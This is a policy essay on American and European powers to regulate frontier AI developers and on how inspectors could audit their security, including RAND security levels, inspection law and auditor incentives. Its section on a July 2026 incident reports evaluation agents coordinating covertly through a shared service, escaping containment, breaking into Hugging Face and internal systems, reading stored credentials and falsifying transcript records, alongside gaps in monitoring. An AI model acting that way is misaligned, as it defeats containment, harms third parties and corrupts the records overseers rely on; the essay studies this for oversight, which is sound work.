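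The power to designate particular models or developers case by case would let the agency cover the model at 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The European Union's AI Act would cover that model without designation, because it presumes that a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The Act also lets the European Commission designate models below that threshold, using criteria such as test results and the number of users. Neither American bill includes a similar power. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would let the Energy Secretary propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

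Designation is riskier in the United States than in Europe, because a president who can dismiss the agency's head could use designation against a company he dislikes. If published criteria and a right of appeal limited that risk, it would probably be most sensible to use computing power to decide who must notify the agency, tests to decide which models need the strictest protection, and designation for the exceptions.

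### Models that never leave the company

A developer can use a model for months before releasing it, or never release it. During that time, the model's weights are as valuable to a thief as they would be after release, and the model may be running inside the company's systems with fewer restrictions than customers would face. A law that applies only at release would therefore miss much of the security problem.

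The FRONTIER Act explicitly covers internal use. Large developers would send the government a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Outside assessments of very large developers would have to consider internal use, and the Commerce Secretary could restrict it in an emergency. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would cover a developer as soon as it took steps to start a training run, and officials could then ask for the model's code and weights. But the bill's ban on deploying a model without taking part in government testing would apply only when someone outside the company gets access.

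Whether the law covers models under internal testing became a practical question in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, wanted to add requirements on keeping models contained. As introduced, the bill requires a developer's framework to cover the security of unreleased weights, but it has no comparable requirement to keep a model under test away from the internet.

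### What officials can do under existing law

The Institute for Law & AI concluded that existing powers, even combined, could not create a full licensing system for frontier AI. Those powers can still accomplish a good deal, though each has different limits.

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, lets the president direct industry for national defence, and section 705 lets the government demand information. In 2023 President Biden used the Act to make AI developers report on their training runs, their safety tests and the measures protecting their model weights. Those reports resemble the paperwork for a security audit, but the requirement depended on an executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Officials had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of an industry, so a permanent reporting duty was also open to legal challenge.

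The Act's stronger powers let the president require companies to fill government contracts before other orders and allocate scarce materials. In theory, officials could allocate chips only to developers that met security conditions. The Institute for Law & AI calls this an unprecedentedly aggressive use and points out that no president has used the allocation power since the Cold War. Even during the COVID-19 pandemic, the government used the Act to increase production of masks and ventilators, never to stop production. Congress also has to renew the Act periodically, and the 2019 renewal ran only to September 2025.

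Under export controls, the Commerce Department can quickly block transfers by requiring a licence before a company sends a controlled item abroad or shows it to a foreigner inside the United States. But the rules generally don't apply to software that its maker has published without restriction, so they do little to prevent an open release of weights. They also don't give inspectors the right to enter a building, or cover an American's use of a dangerous model within the United States.

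The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest, after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Act might cover a foreign customer or investor, but it is poorly suited to a purely domestic developer with weak defences.

Finally, procurement conditions reach only companies that want government business. An agency could refuse to buy from a developer that fails a security audit, and most large developers would probably accept the audit. But the same leverage can work against safety. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The law firm Herbert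 Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that a divided appeals court let that label stand in September, although a California court had found a parallel label unconstitutional a month earlier.

### The Fable 5 episode

In June 2026 Anthropic had two new models with the same underlying abilities. Mythos 5 was for selected users, and Fable 5 was for the general public, with more safeguards against misuse in hacking. Anthropic tested those safeguards with the American and British governments before launch. On 2 June the president had signed an executive order setting up voluntary cooperation on such releases.

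Then another American company told senior officials that researchers had found a way round the safeguards, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could access either model. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

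Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The technique had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in describing the problem as small, but officials had given it only verbal evidence, so outsiders had little from the government to compare with its account.

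The letter was of a recognised type. Commerce can send an "is informed" letter that imposes a licence requirement at once, without the public consultation that a new rule would need, and Lawfare thought the legal framework at least plausible on its face. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly for exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Applying one to a chatbot raised several difficulties:

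- Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology.
- In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had taken the view that using software remotely is not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power.
- One of the two legal provisions in the letter concerns military-intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia. The order covered foreigners everywhere. An essay in the Harvard Law Review noted that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

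Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* quotes Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, who thought the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". (An API lets other companies' software use a model.) If he was right, Anthropic withdrew its most capable models worldwide in response to an order that may not have required it.

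Anthropic negotiated a limited return for Mythos 5. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted American organisations to use the model. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the letter referred to Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", without elaborating. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that on the same day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners. OpenAI limited the release at the government's request, and there was no known order against the company.

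Commerce ended the controls on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, 2026). Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cited a report that Lutnick lifted the ban on Fable after Anthropic agreed to proactively look for and address security risks. Anthropic also promised to give the government its frontier models before release and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common severity scale for such bypasses.

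No court ruled on any of this. The only known challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, which argued that the order went beyond the export control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It dropped the case once access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* notes. Anthropic was preparing to go public, and Bove said open hostility with the administration could have obstructed those plans. A developer in that position will often settle even if it has a good legal case, which leaves the government able to use the same letter again.

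The letter worked within hours as an emergency measure, but it could not directly require better safeguards, and it affected Americans only because of a technical accident. Anthropic's concessions are similar to what a safety agency might reasonably demand, but they came out of private talks and bound only one company. Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute makes the process transparent and bases it on technical facts. This position is right, although it also serves the interests of a company that has just lost a product for 18 days.

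### What the bills would add

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a larger plan, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which Obernolte and Trahan published as a discussion draft in June. Its first title covers the governance of frontier AI. The 269-page draft also dealt with jobs, cybersecurity and research, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours.

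The draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). State attorneys general could still have sought penalties, but the federal government could have frozen a state's lawsuit by filing its own, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In July the sponsors introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill, which *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents as a product of the same framework.

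The table compares the FRONTIER Act and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, as introduced, with the European law already in force.

| Power | FRONTIER Act | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Developers hire outside auditors; Commerce can demand extra assessments of the largest | Energy Department tests models | Commission can evaluate models or appoint experts to do so |
| Order changes | Minimum rules for safety frameworks; specific restrictions in an emergency | No, only recommendations | Yes, backed by fines |
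| Block release | Yes, for an imminent catastrophic risk | Only if the developer fails to take part in testing | Yes, including withdrawal after release |
| Compel information | Yes, including incident reports and audit records | Yes, including code, training data and weights | Yes, including access to the model |
| Override state law | Yes, on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting | No provision | Not applicable |

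Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, a developer that refused to take part in testing would pay at least $1 million a day and could not release its model. The bill is weaker than these penalties suggest, because it does not require a model to pass the tests. A company could hand everything over, receive a report that its model was dangerous, and release it anyway. The programme is mainly a way for Congress to gather evidence before it designs something permanent, and it would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill also allows the Energy Department to collect model weights, which would give a foreign intelligence service a second place to steal them from. A draft from the Office of Senator Blackburn contains sections with nearly the same titles.

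The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary stop a model, but only if the Secretary finds an imminent risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The bypass that Anthropic described would probably not meet that threshold, though a stolen model that could shut down power stations might.

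In an emergency, an order could depend on whether the developer has specified security measures in place. The Secretary could therefore suspend a training run until the company had improved its defences, which is close to ordering it to move the work to a secure site. The bill's powers are much weaker outside an emergency. An auditor could report that a company's defences would not stop a foreign intelligence service, and the largest developers would have to explain how they intended to respond, but nobody could order them to adopt a particular fix. This is the bill's biggest gap on security, because the aim is to act before a theft happens.

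The bill also would not entirely prevent another Fable 5 episode. It would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official who gave a different reason, such as the danger of foreign intelligence services using the model, could argue that this rule did not apply. Before making the full finding, the Secretary could also issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, long enough to cover the entire Fable 5 ban.

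The FRONTIER Act's limits on state law are narrower than the June draft's but have no expiry date. The Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on developers in the subjects it covers, but it is not entirely clear how this would affect rules that states already have. States could still protect children and regulate businesses that use AI. Their attorneys general could choose to help enforce the federal rules, which would matter if an administration lost interest in enforcing them.

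None of these bills had become law by December 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that in June a House committee advanced a measure to give CAISI a permanent basis in law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Hawley and Blumenthal were then pressing for a vote on their bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). But House Speaker Mike Johnson had ruled out action before the November elections, and the president had called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. Other proposals include a bipartisan House bill to require a human-operated "kill switch" and a draft from Anthropic.

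### The European Union's powers

The European Commission already holds most of the powers that the American bills would create. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect their models with adequate cybersecurity. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and, if those are insufficient, evaluate the model itself through an API or the source code. It can then require the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

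The Commission is a political body with no separate, independent regulator, and it cannot require companies to do their research in a secure facility. But it does not depend on the American government or any developer, so it is the closest existing body to an independent overseer of the American companies.

Its first big test may concern models that were not on the market. On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and broke into other systems. In October, The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) had reported that the Commission was already asking how the two companies contained and tested their models. It also reported that some lawyers thought the law did not cover such testing.

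Those lawyers have a serious argument, because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. That seems to cover an evaluation of an unreleased model. The exemption excludes testing "in real world conditions", but the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose. An agent that escapes and breaks into another company's computers does not fit that definition well, even though it is acting in the real world.

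The Commission can argue more strongly from the duties themselves, which require a provider of a model with systemic risk to deal with risks that may arise from the model's development as well as from its sale or use. Including development would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The two provisions are consistent if the exemption protects a model only until its release, after which the Commission may ask how the provider managed the risks of building it. On that reading, whether the law covered the agents would depend largely on whether they ran on models that the companies had already released in Europe or later released there. A model that a company never released could remain outside the law, however poorly the company guarded it.

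## Auditing a developer's operational security

An agency with clear legal authority over a developer still has to find out whether the developer's defences work, because a company with excellent written policies can still be poorly defended. A thorough audit follows much the same steps in any industry. Inspectors choose a standard, list what needs protecting, get access to premises and records, interview staff, test the defences, grade what they find, set dates for repairs, and come back unannounced. American regulators have used most of these steps for decades at nuclear plants, defence contractors and electricity companies. AI companies present a new difficulty because many of the users with access to their systems are AI agents.

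### Choosing a standard

The easiest standard to apply is the developer's own policy, since it already exists and the company can hardly call it unreasonable. OpenAI proposes yearly audits that would partly use this standard, checking that a large developer meets its legal duties and carries out its own safety framework. But a company with a weak framework could pass much of that audit easily. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) therefore separates compliance from adequacy. Accredited private firms could eventually help check whether a developer follows its framework, but only the government would judge whether the framework is good enough.

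The usual scale for judging whether a developer's security is adequate comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker than the last. RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and collected 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. Experts then estimated how feasible each method was for each class of attacker. RAND assigned the safeguards against a method to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use that method. For example, eight methods seemed out of reach for criminals but feasible for states, so a company needs defences against them only at SL4 or SL5.

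| Level | Attacker it should stop | Typical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | Software updates, passwords, virus scanning |
| SL2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | Normal good practice at a well-run technology company, such as two-step login |
| SL3 | A criminal gang or a hostile employee | Few copies of the weights, few people with access, a programme to detect insider threats |
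| SL4 | A routine operation by a leading intelligence service | Tight limits on how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights |
| SL5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | Near-total isolation, specially checked hardware, help from government security agencies |

The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL4 should also have everything in SL1 to SL3. But even a company with every SL4 safeguard could lose its weights to an SL4 attacker. RAND's experts agreed much less about the capabilities of states than about those of criminals, and many state operations never become public. The scale also covers only the theft of weights, not tampering with a model or a model breaking out of its test environment on its own, so an agency that used it as its whole standard would leave out a large part of operational security.

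Later work has filled some of the gaps. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* proposes five parallel levels for research secrets and lists 44 ways to steal them. These secrets are harder to protect than model weights because an employee can give one away in a short conversation. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, more than 50 people from AI labs, government, chip companies and data centres are helping to turn Security Level 5 into a full technical standard. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach that level.

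For the more ordinary parts of a data centre, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends starting from the strictest general set of controls published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Companies would then document where AI chips and the networks between them need different controls. A new agency could probably get a usable standard most quickly by taking most of the detail from the existing controls and using RAND's levels to decide how strong an attacker the whole system must withstand.

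Developers have started to describe their security in similar terms. Since 2025, Google DeepMind's safety framework has recommended a RAND level for each dangerous ability. Anthropic said in May 2025 that the defences around its most capable model should stop criminal groups and most insiders, but it excluded the most sophisticated insiders and states that specifically target the company. These are the companies' own targets and assessments, and outsiders have had little chance to check them. Fist and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that AI companies could not prevent a well-resourced state from taking their weights, and that no commercial AI data centre was close to SL5. An agency that demanded SL5 immediately would fail every developer without learning which were most at risk. It would do better to require a level that companies can reach now and set dates for the higher ones.

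### Listing what needs protection

The inspectors next ask for an inventory of every copy of the weights, every account that can reach them, the research secrets, the models now running, the tools that monitor those models, and the outside firms with access to any of this. Making the list often improves security by itself, since a company may find a forgotten copy of its weights on a poorly protected server.

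An inventory is limited to what the company knows about and chooses to mention, but inspectors can check it against records the company keeps for other reasons, such as cloud bills, chip purchases and payments to contractors. If a developer has paid for 40,000 chips and its inventory lists only 36,000, it should explain how the other 4,000 are being used.

An audit confined to the developer's own offices would miss its contractors. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which its models acted beyond the intended boundaries of a test. Such partners sometimes receive models with lowered safeguards so that they can measure what the models can do, and they may need stronger containment than ordinary customers. The law should either let inspectors visit contractors or make developers write inspection rights into their contracts.

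The inventory is also likely to omit the company's own AI agents. A conventional audit lists employees and checks their accounts, but an agent may also hold passwords, read source code and run unmonitored for days. The inventory should treat each kind of agent as a user and record what it can access, who monitors it and who can stop it.

### Entry, records and warrants

Inspectors in the United States usually need a warrant to enter a private business if its owner refuses to let them in. The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches protects businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that the owner of an electrical and plumbing firm in Idaho was entitled to turn away a workplace safety inspector who had no warrant.

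An inspection warrant is much easier to get than a criminal one. The agency doesn't need evidence of wrongdoing if it can show the judge that it chose the company under a neutral plan, such as inspecting every covered developer in random order. The judge can also issue the warrant without telling the company, so the visit can still be a surprise.

Inspectors may not need a warrant in a few closely regulated industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), which concerned a junkyard, the US Supreme Court set three conditions. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business, warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the statute must limit when, where and what inspectors may search. But in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court counted only four such industries (liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards) and refused to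 add hotels.

Frontier AI has little history of close regulation, which would help a developer that insisted on a warrant. The government could reply that a stolen AI model might pose a clear and significant risk to public welfare, which the Court said hotels do not. The outcome is hard to predict, and a statute that relied on the exception could lead to years of litigation, so Congress would be wiser to provide for ordinary inspection warrants. Companies can also consent to inspections, and defence contractors do so as a condition of handling classified information. In an emergency, officials can enter without a warrant.

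In *Patel*, the Court held that a hotel owner must have a chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review a demand for guest records before facing a penalty for refusing it. Officers who suspected tampering could guard the records in the meantime. For an AI company, the equivalent would be an order to preserve its logs while it contests the demand. The agency should request this order at the start because companies routinely delete old logs.

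The most useful records are those that nobody wrote for an inspector: access logs, reports of past incidents, results of internal tests, and the list of people managers have excused from a rule. They help inspectors detect paper compliance, where a company has all the right documents but doesn't do what they describe. Suppose a policy requires the company to close employees' accounts on the day they leave, and a manager has signed a form each quarter to confirm that this happened. An inspector can pick 20 people who left last year and look up when their accounts were closed.

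Inspectors can create security risks if they take copies of sensitive material away. They should read the most sensitive records on the developer's premises, and they should rarely, if ever, need the model weights.

### Interviews and samples

Interviews show how staff behave when the written procedure is inconvenient. The best people to ask are often those far from the compliance department, such as the engineer who answers alarms at night. An inspector might ask that engineer and a senior manager, separately, who can stop a training run at three in the morning. If they give different answers, the company may lose hours in an emergency.

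Staff may be reluctant to speak freely if a company lawyer is in the room or if they fear for their jobs. Private interviews and legal protection for whistleblowers help. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of seven American security regimes, includes whistleblower protection in the strictest of its governance models for AI.

A large developer has too many accounts for inspectors to check by hand, so they take a random sample. Suppose that 2 per cent of the accounts with special privileges are misconfigured, for example because they lack two-step login. The chance that any one account is sound is 0.98, and the chance that all 150 in a sample are sound is 0.98 multiplied by itself 150 times. The chance of finding at least one bad account is therefore:

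1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.048 ≈ 95 per cent

This calculation assumes that the inspectors choose the accounts at random and recognise any bad account they examine. It is invalid if the company chooses the sample.

On average, the inspectors will find three bad accounts. If the company has 2,000 privileged accounts, about 37 others will still be bad, and an attacker may need only one. Inspectors should therefore treat the three as evidence of a faulty process for setting up accounts and order the company to check every privileged account.

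Sampling is much less useful for finding a single hidden insider. Suppose that one of a company's 3,000 employees secretly works for a foreign intelligence service. A random sample of 150 employees has only a 5 per cent chance of including the spy, and inspectors would have to interview 2,850 people to raise that chance to 95 per cent. Unlike a misconfigured account, a spy will also have prepared for an interview. If an interviewer would notice something wrong one time in ten, the overall chance of detecting the spy with a sample of 150 is 0.5 per cent.

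An audit can do more about insiders by checking how much damage one person could do. Inspectors can see whether anyone can copy the weights without a second person's approval. With the company's permission, they can ask an authorised employee to try moving a large dummy file out of the protected system, and time how long it takes anyone to notice.

### Testing the defences

Inspectors can learn a lot from trying to break in. The best-developed American example is at nuclear power plants, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must stage a mock attack at least once every three years. A trained team with simulated weapons tries to reach and "destroy" the equipment that keeps the reactor safe, while the plant's guards try to stop it. The commission defines in advance how strong an attacker the plant must be able to defeat, much as RAND's levels do. The exercise tests whether the guards can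 stop such an attacker, which inspectors could not establish from paperwork.

In an earlier version of the programme, in the 1990s, mock attackers exposed significant weaknesses in nearly half of the evaluations. Those results probably overstated the plants' security. The Government Accountability Office found in 2003 that some plants had added guards or barriers for the exercise, and that the attackers had no training in terrorist tactics. The commission has since made the exercises more realistic, but plants still learn the date weeks ahead, partly to reduce the risk that a guard shoots a mock attacker.

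Digital tests need much less notice. A few executives have to know about the test so that they can stop it if it goes wrong, but the people who watch for intruders shouldn't be told. The agency should also be wary of limits that the developer asks for. The developer may want to exclude its contractors, its physical premises or the systems it thinks are too fragile to test, but a real attacker would consider targeting all of these.

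If a test team fails to break in, that is only weak evidence that the company could keep out a state. A team of ten with six weeks can imitate a criminal gang fairly well, but it can't reproduce an intelligence operation that lasts years and includes recruiting an employee. For SL4 and SL5, inspectors would have to rely more on reviewing the design of the company's systems, with help from government agencies that carry out such operations. Mitch and colleagues' strictest model provides for independent break-in tests by the government.

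### Grading, repairs and return visits

Inspectors should grade each finding by how much closer it would bring an attacker to something valuable. One unguarded copy of the weights matters more than ten missing signatures, so simply counting findings would be misleading. An agency might allow 48 hours to fix a fault that exposes the weights directly, 30 days for one that removes a single layer of protection, and 90 days for incomplete records. At the deadline, inspectors should repeat the test that revealed the fault, because a company can easily close the ticket without fixing the cause.

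The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which inspects companies that handle classified information, grades them on a five-step scale from superior to unsatisfactory. It normally visits no more than once a year and usually gives notice, but it may arrive unannounced. The main problem has been capacity. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office reported that the agency's predecessor had been unable to review about 60 per cent of cleared facilities in fiscal year 2016. An AI oversight agency should be able to avoid this capacity problem more easily because it would have far fewer companies to visit.

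The North American Electric Reliability Corporation and its regional partners audit the most important grid operators at least every three years, with about 90 days' notice. The notice gives a company time to tidy up before an audit, and its security can slip in the up to three years between audits. In 2019 the corporation penalised one group of companies for 127 violations of its security standards, many of them long-running. It considered 13 of the 127 serious.

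Nobody seems to know which of these approaches prevents the most break-ins. Mitch and colleagues could not rank the regimes they studied because so little data on the regulated companies' security is public. They did conclude that weak verification or enforcement tends to leave more gaps in compliance. An AI agency could help by publishing anonymous aggregate data on the problems it finds and how quickly companies fix them.

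A three-year cycle would be far too slow for AI, since a developer may replace its best model several times in that period. ARI proposes a permanent team for each developer, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks, with extra examinations after an incident or a whistleblower's report. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly keeps resident inspectors at operating nuclear plants. This looks affordable because there are only a handful of developers to cover. But inspectors who spend years with one company may become too lenient, so a different team should make the unannounced visits.

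### What an audit would have made of the July 2026 break-in

The break-in by OpenAI's agents is the best available test of this procedure because there are two detailed accounts of it. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and on the same day METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

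OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. It gave each agent a task inside an isolated virtual computer and meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other were among those 198.

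Agents that were stuck found that they could leave messages for each other in a shared service for installing software. METR found that about 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently looking mainly for clues about how OpenAI would score the exercises. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. Agents also broke into OpenAI's research systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a tool the company used to monitor security.

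OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. The table lists the warnings reported by OpenAI and Axios alongside the audit steps that might have led to action on them.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response | Relevant audit step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July problems | Interviews and incident records |
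| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using a message board | On-call staff let the evaluation continue | Finding out who can stop a run, and when they must |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity brought down the shared software service | The security team closed some holes and rebuilt it, and evaluations resumed | Checking that repairs deal with the cause |
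| 8–13 July | Agents set up a new message board and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI's monitoring of agents' reasoning was not running on these evaluations | Listing what the company does and doesn't monitor |

An audit at almost any time in the spring could have found the gap in monitoring. OpenAI already had software that read its models' reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but didn't use it on these evaluations. An inspector who asked for a list of monitored systems would have seen that the company was testing its agents' hacking skills with less supervision than it gave to routine programming. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. That estimate may be optimistic, since the company made it after studying what the agents had done.

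A design review could also have identified the shared software service as a risk, because it had internet access and could be used by agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. Inspectors could have asked what would happen if the agents tried to misuse the service, even without knowing exactly how they would do it.

An audit would probably have missed the particular flaws that the agents exploited, because even the companies that made the software did not know about some of them. Timing would have mattered too. The agents set up the new board on 8 July, 57 days after the first message on 12 May. A single surprise visit on a random day of the year would have had a 16 per cent chance of falling in that period, and visits every 91 days would have had about a 63 per cent chance. A permanent team would have been there throughout, but it would still have needed somebody to tell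 it about the message board or a reason to read the agents' logs.

Reading a random sample of those logs might have worked well once the July attack was under way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If the number was 50,000, the 1,200 on the message board made up 2.4 per cent of them, and a sample of 150 logs would have had about a 97 per cent chance of including at least one. The agents were easier to find than a human spy because there were so many of them and they often wrote openly in their reasoning about what they were doing. But only three days passed between the first message on the new board and the break-in at Hugging Face, so people would have had to read the logs daily. OpenAI found that this kind of communication was rare in the earlier training runs, so a sample could easily have missed it there.

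RAND's scale would have helped only a little, because the agents were not trying to steal OpenAI's weights. A developer could have scored well on protecting its weights from theft while its own models were breaking into somebody else's computers. Axios noted that Meta, like Anthropic, has disclosed similar break-ins during testing. An agency's standard therefore needs separate requirements for containing models, including rules on when staff must stop a run. Under a rule OpenAI has since adopted, which inspectors could test, responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

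METR's investigation also gives some idea of what auditors need. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They interviewed nine researchers and examined about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI decided which dates they could examine. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the company's plans for repairs, so METR could explain what the agents did but not judge whether OpenAI's defences were adequate.

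OpenAI also controlled the evidence. The researchers could not search its systems directly, and for the first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts that the company had selected. After METR pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI supplied 1,196 more, some of which overlapped with the first set. METR then checked how complete the records were by picking 100 messages at random and trying to find the agent that had written each one. It concluded that it had records of a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board. This is a good technique for any inspector because it uses one set of records to detect gaps in another.

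OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR said the report noted every omission that mattered to its conclusions. METR stood by its findings but admitted it had worried, while negotiating the text, that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. An agency with a legal right of entry would not have to weigh candor against future access.

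Agents had successfully falsified the record of a command or its result in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, which made some of the evidence unreliable in a way that auditors of human organisations rarely encounter. All the cases METR found were small tests, but more skilful falsification would have been harder to notice. Inspectors should therefore insist that developers keep a second set of logs on a system that no agent can reach.

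The transcripts were so long that METR had to rely on AI to read most of them. It used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and found that the model made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. METR saw no sign that the model lied, but was not confident that it would have caught a lie. An agency would also need AI to read that much text, but could reduce these risks by using a model from a different developer and having people check a random sample of its conclusions against the original logs.

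## Choosing the auditors and keeping them honest

METR investigated OpenAI by invitation and on the company's terms. An agency with legal powers could send its own inspectors instead. It could also require each developer to hire a private auditor, or choose the auditors itself and pay them from a fund that all developers pay into.

| | Government inspectors | Private auditors the company hires | Private auditors the agency assigns |
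|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Hard to recruit on federal pay | Can pay market rates | Can pay market rates |
| Security clearance | The agency can arrange it | Needs a government sponsor | The agency can be the sponsor |
| Speed | Slow to build up, quick once in place | Can start within weeks | The agency must first vet a pool of firms |
| Who pays | Taxpayers, or developers through a levy | The company | Developers, through a levy |
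| Main conflict of interest | May want a job at the developer | Wants the developer's next contract, and perhaps a job | May want a job at the developer |

For audits at the highest security levels, getting auditors security clearance is a bigger obstacle than pay. To judge whether a company could resist a foreign intelligence service, an auditor has to know what such services can do, and much of that is classified. In the United States, a government body has to establish that a private firm needs access before the firm can get it, and vetting the staff can take months.

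For everything else, a company-hired auditor looks like the easiest choice, because good firms could start soon and the public would pay nothing. But the company being audited then decides whether the auditor gets its next contract. The evidence on how much this matters is unusually good, though it comes from factories.

### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year trial with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had needed a yearly audit. For the plants in the trial, a private firm visited three times a year, measured the pollution and sent the results to the regulator. The plant chose and paid the firm.

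The system's formal safeguards were respectable. The regulator certified audit teams every two years, team members needed relevant degrees, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. But plants shopped around for auditors. A proper audit cost around 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, while plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

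The trial included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
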